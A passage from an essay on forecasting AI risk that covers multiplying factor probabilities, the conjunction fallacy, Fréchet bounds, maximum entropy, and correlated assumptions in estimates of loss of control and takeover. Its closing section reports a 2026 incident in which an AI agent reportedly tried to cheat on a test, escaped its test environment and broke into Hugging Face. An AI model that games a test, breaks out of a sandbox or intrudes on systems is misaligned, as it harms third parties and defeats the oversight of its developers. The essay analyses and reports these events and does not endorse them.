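| 0.9 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.995 |

A credence of 0.9 in a story with twenty independent, equally likely parts requires a credence of about 0.995 in each part, which means being wrong about such questions only once in 200 times. If one part gets only 0.95, the other nineteen need about 0.997 each. If any part gets less than 0.9, the whole story can't reach 0.9, even if the other parts are certain.

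Surprisal makes these products easier to track. An event with probability p has a surprisal of log₂(1/p) bits. An event with probability 1/2, such as a fair coin landing heads, has a surprisal of one bit, and an event with probability 1/4, such as two heads in a row, has two. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the surprisals of independent answers add up to the surprisal of the full outcome. An answer with probability 0.9 contributes 0.152 bits, and twenty of them contribute 3.04 bits, which corresponds to the probability of 0.12 above.

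For a whole story to have a credence of 0.9, the surprisals of its answers must add up to 0.152 bits, but a single answer with probability 0.7 has a surprisal of 0.515 bits, more than three times that total. Surprisal also shows where a story's improbability comes from. If a story has nine answers at 0.95 and one at 0.2, its probability is only about 0.13. The nine contribute 0.67 bits between them and the one contributes 2.32, so most of the improbability comes from that one answer. Surprisals still add when the factors depend on each other, but the forecaster then has to calculate each one from the conditional probabilities in the chain rule instead of the marginals.

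### The five-factor example with 0.7 on each likelier answer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to each of fast growth, hard alignment, concentrated power, weak coordination and loss of control, and 0.3 to the alternative in each case. Under a product prior, the probability of a full outcome depends only on how many of the less likely alternatives it contains.

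| Less likely answers in the outcome | Number of full outcomes | Probability of each | Probability of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.072 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.031 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.013 | 0.132 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0057 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |

The most likely future, in which the more likely answer to each of the five questions holds, has a probability of 0.7^5 = 0.168. The opposite future, in which none of those answers holds, has a probability of 0.3^5 = 0.0024. The most likely future is about 70 times as probable as its opposite, but the odds against the most likely future are still about five to one.

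The probability is also spread over many futures. The six likeliest cover 53% of it, the sixteen likeliest cover 84%, and covering 90% takes 21 of the 32. A planning team that wrote scenarios for the four likeliest futures would cover only 38%, even though the likelier answer to each question is more than twice as probable as its alternative.

The most likely future is atypical too. It contains none of the less likely answers, but the forecaster should expect 1.5 of them on average. This matters when reading a detailed scenario as a forecast. AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes a rapid path to superhuman AI. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". Real events would probably include a war, a scandal or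 a sudden change in the law. According to the commentary, adding a few such surprises would make the scenario more realistic in its strangeness but less likely, since those particular surprises probably won't happen. It concludes that the most likely single story has humans losing control at the end of 2027, while the median story has this happening around 2030 or 2031. The scenario's own team saw a smaller gap between the most likely year and the median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI progress rapidly accelerates, moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

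The most likely year for a milestone can differ from the year it arrives in the most likely scenario. Suppose a milestone comes in 2027 if nothing goes wrong, and five independent setbacks each have a 0.3 chance of happening and delaying it by a year. The most likely scenario has no setbacks and reaches the milestone in 2027, with a probability of 0.168. But five different scenarios have exactly one setback, and together they give 2028 a probability of 0.360. 2028 is the most likely year, and it is also the median because the chance of 2029 or later is 0.47.

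### Broad outcomes and the ceiling

"Humans lose control" can have a probability above the 0.168 limit because it covers 16 of the 32 full outcomes. Their probabilities add up to 0.7, the probability the forecaster originally gave to loss of control. More generally, if the factors are independent, a description that specifies only some of them can be no more probable than the product of the largest marginals for those factors.

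| Description | Full outcomes it includes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control | 16 | 0.700 |
| … and alignment is hard | 8 | 0.490 |
| … and coordination is weak | 4 | 0.343 |
| … and capability growth is fast | 2 | 0.240 |
| … and power is concentrated | 1 | 0.168 |

The probabilities of the other four factors don't limit the probability of loss of control in the first row. If the other four stay at 0.7 and the probability of loss of control is 0.99, the most likely full outcome has a probability of 0.7^4 × 0.99 = 0.24. If the probability of loss of control is 0.01 instead, the most likely full outcome has the same probability, but people keep control in it. So even when no full outcome has a probability above 0.24, loss of control can be nearly certain or very unlikely.

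It is therefore a mistake to argue, as people do, that losing control is unlikely because one detailed story about it is improbable. Fifteen other full outcomes also end in loss of control. People make the same mistake when they argue against success because one detailed story about it is improbable. Adding a sixth question with an answer at 0.7, such as whether the leading developer is a private company, would lower the probability of the most likely full outcome from 0.168 to 0.118 but leave the probability of losing control at 0.7. Forecasters can make a full outcome as improbable as they like by adding questions to the model, so we can learn little from its probability unless we know how many questions the model contains.

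Some broad outcomes become likely precisely because the ceiling on a full outcome is low. Suppose a society faces ten independent dangers and each has a 0.1 chance of happening. The future in which none happens is a full outcome, and its probability is 0.9^10 = 0.35. The chance that at least one happens is everything else:

1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65

No individual danger is likely, and the future without any of them is by far the most likely of the 1,024 fully specified futures. Still, at least one of the dangers will more likely than not occur.

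Small errors change this result a lot when a forecaster makes them in the same direction for every danger. If each danger has a chance of 0.05, the chance of at least one is 0.40. If each has a chance of 0.15, it is 0.80. Few people can reliably tell 0.05 from 0.15 for an event that has never happened, so a list of ten small dangers is much better support for the claim that the total risk is substantial than for the specific figure of 0.65. The calculation also assumes that the dangers are independent. If they all stem from a common cause, they tend to happen together or not at all, and the chance of at least one can be far lower.

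### Why detailed stories convince

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, just as a sea-level rise of over two metres can't be more probable than a rise of over one metre. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule and stress that it holds whether or not the events are independent. They also showed that people often break it, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

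Some of their evidence comes from 115 professional forecasters, most of them analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, whom they tested at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the geometric mean of their answers was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Their geometric mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. In a similar pair of questions, the mean estimate was 0.22% for a 30% drop in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

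The extra detail makes a story seem more likely mainly by supplying a cause. In another experiment, 58% of 115 students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. The higher conditional probability would then act as an anchor and raise their estimate for the combination. Suppose a reader hears that rapid progress and weak coordination will lead people to lose control of AI. She thinks there is a 0.5 chance that both conditions hold, and a 0.8 chance of losing control if they do. The whole story then has a probability of 0.4, but it feels to her as likely as something with a probability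 of 0.8.

Critics of this research, including the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, argue that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary speech, so people who rank a detailed story higher may not be making a mistake about probability. People might also read the bare statement as excluding the added detail. These objections have more force against experiments where participants rank statements than against the Istanbul experiment, where forecasters gave percentages. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay on these experiments, adds that each Istanbul group saw only one statement, so the first group had no reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". The essay then asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

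Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set bounds on its probability. But they objected to using scenarios as the main way of judging probabilities, partly because relying on scenarios biases people towards outcomes that need a sequence of likely steps and against outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. In the example of the ten dangers above, "nothing goes wrong" is a single story with ten steps at 0.9 each. "Something goes wrong" is almost twice as likely, but it can happen in many different ways, so it doesn't form a single story.

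Simple changes to a question reduce the error. When students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure than the first. That fell to 31% when students also estimated the percentage over 55 before estimating the combination, and to 25% when the question asked about 100 individual men. A forecaster can do the same by writing down each factor's probability before judging a combination, or by imagining 100 futures. In the five-factor example, humans lose control in 70 of those futures, but only about 17 match the most likely outcome on all five factors.

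### What remains without independence

The ceiling depends on independence as well as on the marginals. Without it, the marginals generally give only a range for the probability that several answers all hold. *An Inequality Paradigm for Probabilistic Knowledge* makes the general point that a set of probability statements usually fixes upper and lower bounds on other statements, not exact values. For the probability that n answers all hold, these are the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

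max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n hold) ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

The upper bound again follows from the conjunction rule, since the probability that all the answers are true cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one. The lower bound holds because the probability that at least one answer is false is no greater than the sum of their individual probabilities of being false, so the probability that all are true is at least one minus that sum.

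The chances of failure for the five answers at 0.7 add up to more than 1 (1.5), so the future that is most likely under the product model could have a probability as low as 0. Its probability could also be as high as 0.7, and both extremes are possible. If the five answers always hold or fail together, that future has a probability of 0.7. If exactly three or exactly four answers hold, with equal probability and with every combination of each size equally likely, each answer still has a probability of 0.7 but all five never hold together.

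The width of the range depends on the number of factors and how close the marginals are to 1.

| Number of answers | Probability of each | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.590 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.349 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.122 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.818 | 0.99 |

The marginals in the last row are 0.99, so assuming independence can't cause much error there. Long-run questions about AI rarely justify marginals that high. In their 1986 paper *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, Wise and Henrion compared the two bounds with the product for a pair of events and noted that the possible error grows as the probabilities approach 0.5, where unsure forecasters tend to put them.

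So a high credence in a complete story can be coherent. Suppose someone accepts all five marginals of 0.7 but gives the full outcome 0.6. Her numbers satisfy the rules of probability, but they imply that if growth turns out fast, there is an 86% chance (0.6 / 0.7) that all four other questions will go the likelier way, compared with 24% under independence. She needs to explain why the answers are so strongly correlated. The ceiling is most useful as a test of this kind, because anyone whose credence exceeds it must either raise the marginals or defend the dependence.

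The chance that at least one event happens has corresponding bounds. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give them for two events with probabilities 0.3 and 0.8. If the less likely event happens only when the other does, the chance of at least one is 0.8. If they are independent it is 0.86, and if they overlap as little as possible it is 1. For the ten dangers, the individual probabilities of 0.1 alone allow any answer from 0.1, if all ten occur together, to 1, if exactly one occurs in every case. The figure of 0.65 assumes they are independent.

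As the example of the two coins showed, independence in every pair is not enough to justify multiplying. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, worked out how much a check on pairs achieves. When every pair of events is independent, the chance of at least one can be as high as the sum of the probabilities minus the largest probability times the sum of the others, up to a maximum of 1. For the ten dangers this gives

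1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91

The check lowers the upper limit from 1 to 0.91, which is still well above 0.65. Ramachandra and Natarajan prove that pairwise independence never lowers this limit by more than a quarter.

The probability of a full outcome is similarly uncertain. Suppose that exactly two of the five likelier answers hold with probability 0.1, exactly three with probability 0.6 and all five with probability 0.3, and that every combination of a given size is equally likely. Each answer then holds with probability 0.7, and both answers in any pair hold with probability 0.49, as under independence. But all five hold with probability 0.3, while multiplying their individual probabilities gives 0.168, and no check on pairs could detect this difference.

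### Why the product is the default choice

If the marginals allow anything from 0 to 0.7, it is fair to ask why anyone would settle on 0.168. The usual justification is the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a distribution is its average surprisal:

H = the sum, over all full outcomes, of P × log₂(1/P)

Entropy is high when probability is spread widely across outcomes and zero when one outcome is certain. A forecaster who follows the maximum entropy principle chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what she knows, so that she assumes no pattern her information doesn't support.

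If a forecaster knows only the marginal probabilities of the factors, maximizing entropy always selects their product, because the entropy of a joint distribution cannot exceed the sum of the entropies of its factors and equals that sum only when the factors are independent. For example, if two factors each have two possible answers, and the likelier answer to each has probability 0.7, the forecaster only has to choose the probability that both likelier answers hold. The marginals then determine the probabilities of the other three combinations.

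| Probability that both likelier answers hold | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.40 (the lowest possible) | 1.57 |
| 0.49 (independence) | 1.76 |
| 0.60 | 1.57 |
| 0.70 (the highest possible) | 0.88 |

Wise and Henrion defend this choice by arguing that any assumed correlation adds information nobody has supplied. They also cite a proof by Shore and Johnson that, under a few conditions they consider weak and highly desirable, any other method must give the same results.

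The argument justifies the product as a starting point for someone who knows only the marginals, but it is not evidence that the factors are independent. Forecasters of AI usually know more than the marginals. Almost everyone who thinks about alignment, for example, believes that its difficulty bears on whether people keep control. A forecaster who leaves that belief out of her model has not made a neutral choice, because the maximum-entropy principle requires her to include it. She can add a conditional probability to her constraints and find the highest-entropy distribution again, which will generally no longer be the product. Montiel and Bickel (2013) report that two earlier studies found the maximum-entropy method more accurate than assuming independence. Both studies tested it only on their own illustrative examples, so the result shows that extra assessments can help, but not how much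 they would help with a question like this one.

Like the principle of indifference, maximum entropy gives answers that depend on how the forecaster divides the future. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller ask for the probability that an object is colourful when nothing is known about it. If "colourful" is the only proposition in the model, maximum entropy gives 1/2. If the model has separate propositions for red, blue and green, and "colourful" means at least one of them is true, maximum entropy gives each an independent probability of 1/2, so the answer is 1 − (1/2)^3 = 7/8.

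Basing the marginal probabilities on evidence does not remove this problem, because factors that are independent under one description may be dependent under another. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both assign a probability of 0.7 to alignment being hard and 0.58 to people losing control. Ana treats these as independent factors, so her probability for both is 0.7 × 0.58 = 0.41. Ben's factors are whether alignment is hard and whether control "follows" alignment, meaning that people lose control if alignment is hard and keep it if alignment is easy. He treats these as independent and gives each a probability of 0.7. People then lose control if alignment is hard and control follows it, or if alignment is easy and control doesn't follow it, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, the same as Ana's figure. But his probability for hard alignment together with loss of control is 0.7 × 0.7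 = 0.49. They disagree because each assumed that a different pair of factors was independent.

Halpern and Koller prove that a procedure whose conclusions never depend on how people describe the problem cannot include even a weak default assumption of independence. They suggest that the choice of language may carry information, since people tend to choose concepts that reflect how they think the world is organised. That is a reason to define factors around processes that seem to operate separately, but anyone who does so has to defend the claim that those processes are independent.

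### No learning from one factor about another

Under a product prior, evidence about one factor alone doesn't change the marginal probabilities of the others. In the five-factor example, the probability of losing control starts at 0.7. It stays at 0.7 whether the forecaster learns that growth is fast, alignment is hard, a few actors hold most of the power and states coordinate badly, or learns the opposite about all four.

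The probability of the full outcome rises from 0.168 to 0.24, 0.343, 0.49 and finally 0.7 as the likelier answers come in, because fewer questions remain open. The forecaster's view on whether humans will lose control hasn't changed, although the rise can look like growing support for that prediction.

This removes much of the benefit of splitting the forecast. Capability growth and coordination are useful factors partly because people can observe them before the final outcome, but under a product prior those observations don't change the probability of losing control. A second forecaster might also give hard alignment 0.7, but put the probability of losing control at 0.85 if alignment is hard and 0.35 if it is easy. Her overall probability of losing control is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70, so the two forecasters start with the same marginals. If researchers then show that alignment is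 easy, her probability of losing control falls to 0.35, while the first forecaster's stays at 0.7.

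## Which factors depend on one another, and how much it matters

If learning that alignment is easy would lower a forecaster's probability that humans will lose control of AI, she is treating the two factors as dependent. Most of the large questions about AI probably depend on each other to some extent. The cause and direction of the dependence matter for a forecast, as does whether the effect is large enough to change the result.

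Two answers are positively dependent if learning one makes the other more probable, and negatively dependent if learning one makes the other less probable. The relation is mutual. If learning that growth is fast makes hard alignment more probable, then learning that alignment is hard makes fast growth more probable too, even if growth affects alignment but alignment doesn't affect growth. Whether the dependence is positive or negative depends on which answers to the two questions are paired, so replacing "fast" with "slow" in this example makes it negative.

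### Causes in the world and assumptions in the forecaster's mind

Sometimes one factor changes another. If capabilities grow fast, researchers have fewer years to work on alignment, and that shortage of time can lead to loss of control. A forecaster can describe this mechanism step by step, and others can look for evidence about each step.

Answers can also depend on each other when neither has any effect on the other. Suppose an engineer knows nothing about a new rocket except that every launch has the same unknown chance of success. No launch affects the next, but each success is evidence that the design is sound. By Laplace's rule her probability of success is 1/2 for the first launch, 2/3 for the second if the first succeeds, 3/4 for the third if both succeed, and so on. The chance of five successes in a row is

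1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 = 1/6

Before the first launch, she gives each of the five launches a probability of 1/2, and multiplying those probabilities gives only 1/32. The difference comes entirely from what she doesn't know about the design.

A forecaster's answers about AI depend on one another when they rest on the same assumption. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), an online essay, gives two examples. Someone who expects sudden jumps in many areas of life will tend to think that alignment methods will abruptly stop working as systems improve, and that a system could abruptly become powerful enough to take over. Someone who thinks that strong incentives usually win will expect companies to build dangerous systems and to deploy them in risky settings. If one prediction in either pair fails, the forecaster should doubt the assumption behind it and become less sure of the other prediction.

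People find it hard to judge later stages in advance as if the earlier ones had already happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, suspected that the statistician Nate Silver had failed to do this when he forecast Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. In a passage that *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes, Yudkowsky guesses that Silver judged the later months of the contest using his existing view of Trump, rather than the view he would hold after watching Trump succeed in the earlier months.

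Forecasters can also learn from a run of failures without finding out which assumption was wrong. The 2023 essay compares a forecaster in this position to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, on Walmart on Tuesday and on Pfizer on Wednesday. She had separate reasons for each trade, and none of the losses is evidence about Boeing itself. She should still hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing on Thursday, because the market has been right three times when she was wrong. People often estimate AI risk in response to someone else's very different figure. If the first few questions turn out the way the other person predicted, they should move towards that person's answers on the rest, even if they still don't understand the reasoning.

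### A common cause in the five-factor example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world is one of two kinds and that the forecaster thinks them equally probable. In the first kind, AI development outpaces the institutions around it, and each of the five likelier answers (fast growth, hard alignment, concentrated power, weak coordination and loss of control) has a probability of 0.95. In the second kind, institutions keep up, and each of those answers has a probability of 0.45. Within each kind of world the factors are independent. Each marginal probability is then

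0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70

A survey that asked about the factors one at a time could not tell this forecaster from one who uses a product prior with 0.7 on each likelier answer. The difference appears in the full outcomes. To find their probabilities, she multiplies within each kind of world and then averages the two results. For the future in which all five likelier answers hold, this gives

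0.5 × 0.95^5 + 0.5 × 0.45^5 = 0.5 × 0.774 + 0.5 × 0.018 = 0.396

and for the future in which none of them holds

0.5 × 0.05^5 + 0.5 × 0.55^5 = 0.025

The product prior gave 0.168 and 0.0024, so the common cause multiplies the first by 2.4 and the second by about ten.

| Less likely answers in the outcome | Number of full outcomes | Probability of each if independent | Probability of each with the common cause |
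|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.168 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0057 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0024 | 0.025 |

Under independence, the future with none of the likelier answers was the least probable of the 32. With dependence, it is the seventh most probable, ahead of every future with two or three of the likelier answers. The most probable futures now hold more of the probability, but the tail is also thicker, so it takes 26 futures instead of 21 to cover 90% of the probability. The probability of losing control is still 0.7. All of these figures lie within the Fréchet bounds, which allow anything from 0 to 0.7 for the likeliest future.

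Learning one answer now changes the others. Suppose growth turns out slow. Slow growth has a probability of 0.05 in the first kind of world and 0.55 in the second, so the probability of being in the first kind falls from one half to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.55), or one in twelve. The probability of hard alignment becomes

1/12 × 0.95 + 11/12 × 0.45 = 0.49

Seeing slow growth, a single surprise, has reduced the probability that alignment is hard from likely to roughly even. Fast growth would have raised it only to 0.79, because fast growth is about twice as probable in the first kind of world as in the second, whereas slow growth is eleven times as probable in the second. The probability of losing control rises to 0.93 if all four of the other factors go the likelier way, and falls to 0.45 if they all go the other way. Under the product prior, it was 0.7 in both cases.

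The size of these effects depends on how different the two kinds of world are. The correlation in the next table measures the dependence between factors that each have two possible answers. It is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if they always go the same way.

| Probability of each likelier answer in the two kinds of world | Correlation between any two factors | All five likelier answers hold | None holds | Next likelier answer after one surprise |
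|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.0024 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.203 | 0.0053 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.311 | 0.016 | 0.57 |
| 0.95 and 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.396 | 0.025 | 0.49 |
| 1.00 and 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.505 | 0.039 | 0.40 |

A correlation of 0.05 more than doubles the probability that none of the more likely answers holds, yet nobody can reliably distinguish it from zero by judgment alone. Very small probabilities are therefore the least trustworthy results of a product prior. The error from assuming independence also grows with the number of factors. With ten factors at 0.7 each, a common cause that is equally likely to set them all to 0.95 or all to 0.45 raises the probability of the most likely future from 0.028 to 0.30.

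For a broad outcome of the "at least one" type, the same sort of dependence lowers the probability. The ten independent dangers with a chance of 0.1 each gave a probability of 0.65 that at least one would happen. If each danger has a chance of 0.19 in half of worlds and 0.01 in the other half, the marginals are unchanged, but the probability of at least one is

1 − (0.5 × 0.81^10 + 0.5 × 0.99^10) = 0.49

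The arithmetic is the same whether the two kinds of world differ in some real condition or stand for two theories the forecaster can't choose between. But a correlation between forecasts of growth and forecasts of alignment isn't enough to predict what a government would achieve by slowing AI down. When the forecaster observes slow growth, her probability of hard alignment falls to 0.49, because slow growth is evidence about which kind of world she is in. If a government instead forces growth to be slow by limiting the size of training runs, for reasons unrelated to the kind of world, she learns nothing about which kind she is in, and her probability stays at 0.70 unless the extra time itself makes alignment easier.

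### The correlations among Carlsmith's reviewers

There is a little evidence on how strongly people's answers correlate. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI multiplies probabilities for six stages, each conditional on the earlier ones. The stages are roughly that advanced AI becomes feasible by 2070, that people have strong incentives to build it, that alignment is hard, that deployed systems seek power, that they succeed in taking over, and that the takeover is an existential catastrophe. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, which Carlsmith published in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

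In June 2023 *Multiple stages of fallacy* used these numbers to check whether reviewers who gave a high probability to one stage also gave high probabilities to others. It converted each probability p into a logit, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and then calculated the correlation across reviewers for each pair of the six stages. Logits stretch the scale near 0 and 1, so moving from 0.98 to 0.99 counts for much more than moving from 0.50 to 0.51. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive.

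If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the chance of two or fewer negative ones would be

(1 + 15 + 105) / 2^15 = 0.4%

The author gives this figure but says readers should put almost no trust in it. The 15 correlations are not independent, since each stage appears in five of them, so the calculation doesn't strictly apply. Even a correct figure would be the probability of the data if there were no real pattern, not the probability that there is no real pattern. The author also asks whether the essay would have included the result if it had pointed the other way.

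The author also had to adjust the data. The author left out one anonymous reviewer and, for Nate Soares of MIRI, entered the square root of 0.95 for stages two and three and the cube root of 0.95 for stages four to six, so that each group multiplies to 0.95. This makes Soares's numbers within a group identical, and with so few reviewers one person can noticeably affect a correlation. The essay appeared before Carlsmith added the philosopher Ben Levinstein's review in July 2023, so it can have used at most about ten reviewers. With ten reviewers, a single correlation has to exceed roughly 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

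The pattern, if real, has more than one possible explanation. Shared assumptions about sudden jumps or incentives would produce it, but it would also appear if some reviewers were more willing than others to write down numbers near 1. Because all six stages lead towards catastrophe, a reviewer's general level of worry could also raise or lower all six of their estimates. Carlsmith later published the individual numbers of 21 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), so anyone could repeat the calculation on a larger group.

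The matrix describes differences between reviewers, and a single reviewer who is certain of one worldview could have no such dependence in her own beliefs. The matrix matters most to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. For her, the reviewers' worldviews act like the two kinds of world in the five-factor example. If she averages the reviewers' probabilities for each stage and then multiplies the averages, she'll usually get too low a probability for the whole sequence.

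### The signs of particular pairs

Forecasters can record links between factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of factors with conditional probabilities attached. To choose those probabilities, they first have to judge whether each factor makes the ones linked to it more or less likely, and for several important links the answer is open to dispute.

The simplest dependence is between how fast capabilities grow and how much time there is to prepare. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligent system built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. He calls both figures very uncertain. By his estimate, the risk is 40% if the system arrives after ten years and 10% if it arrives after forty. If a forecaster gives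 each of these dates a 50% chance, the probability of early arrival followed by catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. Treating arrival date and catastrophe as independent would instead give 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, where 0.25 is the overall probability of catastrophe.

On this account, fast growth and catastrophe are positively dependent, but McAleese gives reasons to think the link is weaker than a fixed rate per year implies. Alignment research becomes more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can be more confident about which techniques the final system will use and can experiment on more capable models, so an extra decade at the beginning might achieve less than an extra year at the end. He also warns of a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates while software lags, so a delay could end in a sudden jump.

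Slow growth could even raise the total risk if the forecast covers catastrophes of every kind. An aligned superintelligence could prevent other disasters, so each year without one leaves people exposed to them. McAleese puts the total risk from natural catastrophes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. A year's delay adds only 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk, while it removes one point of AI risk. Dangers from other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, could be far larger. If they added more than one point a year, slow growth would raise the total risk.

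Forecasters often estimate how likely a takeover is to succeed given that misaligned systems are already attempting it. Whether harder alignment raises or lowers that probability depends mostly on why alignment was hard. If capabilities jumped suddenly and left alignment methods behind, the same jump would help a system overpower people. If alignment was hard because systems behave erratically and don't pursue any aim for long, their attempts would be more likely to fail. Hard alignment also makes success more likely because developers can't safely rely on one system to watch another. It might lead to more attempts as well, since more systems will have aims their developers didn't intend, but the number of attempts is much less relevant when the estimate already assumes one.

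Visible difficulty may also make people more careful. In August 2026, ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reported that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment. The case for a positive link still looks stronger, because developers have good commercial reasons to fix erratic behaviour before release, so the misaligned systems that reach the public will tend to be the ones that behave consistently. Even then, the link is not perfect. *Multiple stages of fallacy* raises the possibility that people could lose control to large networks of individually aligned AI systems.

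Most accounts treat competition and careless deployment as positively dependent. McAleese argues that a careless organisation is more likely to win a race to superintelligence, because it only has to build the system, while a careful one also has to make it safe. He compares this with nuclear fusion, which people used in bombs in the 1950s but still cannot control well enough to generate electricity. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, said that his employer and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Rivalry between states could have the same effect. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes American senators who disagreed over whether slowing AI down would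 give China the lead.

Competition can also give companies a reason to want rules, since a law that slows every company lets each one slow down without losing ground to its rivals. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reported that OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national requirements in September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. Raymond (2026), in *OpenAI、自らAI開発を減速 「安全より競争」を止められるか*, doubted that one company's restraint could last, since a rival that speeds up during the pause may push everybody to speed up again. Competition seems likely to make any single company less careful, but its effect on the rules that bind all of them is uncertain.

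This pair complicates the five-factor example. When many actors share power, more of them can race, which would link dispersed power with loss of control. The common cause above linked loss of control with concentrated power instead. Both links could be right, because a race may end with the winner holding most of the power. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the power factor describes the period before or after the decisive systems arrive.

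Computing supply, cost and progress affect one another. More chips allow more experiments, which speeds up progress, and better algorithms then reduce the computing power needed for a given task. The 2023 forecast of AGI by 2043 assigned a 40% probability to the invention of a way for AGI to learn faster than humans, and 16% to running costs falling below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person. Critics of that forecast argue that a general factor of progress drives both. The 16% is already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the disagreement is about how much their success should raise it.

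The price of computing power can rise or fall when AI progress is fast. A new chip factory lowers prices and speeds up progress, whereas a breakthrough speeds up progress and raises prices, because better AI increases demand for chips. So a forecaster who chooses price as a factor can't tell whether it rises or falls with progress until she knows which came first. The quantity of computing power in use is easier to handle, since it rises with progress in both cases.

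A visible accident makes regulation more likely by giving legislators a reason to act, while effective regulation makes later accidents less likely. If a forecaster asks only whether there will be a serious accident and strong regulation by 2100, the two effects partly cancel, and the overall correlation could be positive or negative. Adding dates to the questions separates the effects. For example, a forecaster could ask whether there will be an accident before 2030 and whether regulation will follow within two years.

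### An accident and the response to it in 2026

One case of this sequence occurred in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on several of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI said at the time that the agent was trying to cheat on a test, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.

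Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was still in committee in late November. The bill covers incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach, which the sponsors cited, began inside one of OpenAI's own tests and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

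On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves through trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The ABC News headline *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) connects the pause with the July attack. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident, and preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Raymond points out that Astra was not directly involved in the incident.

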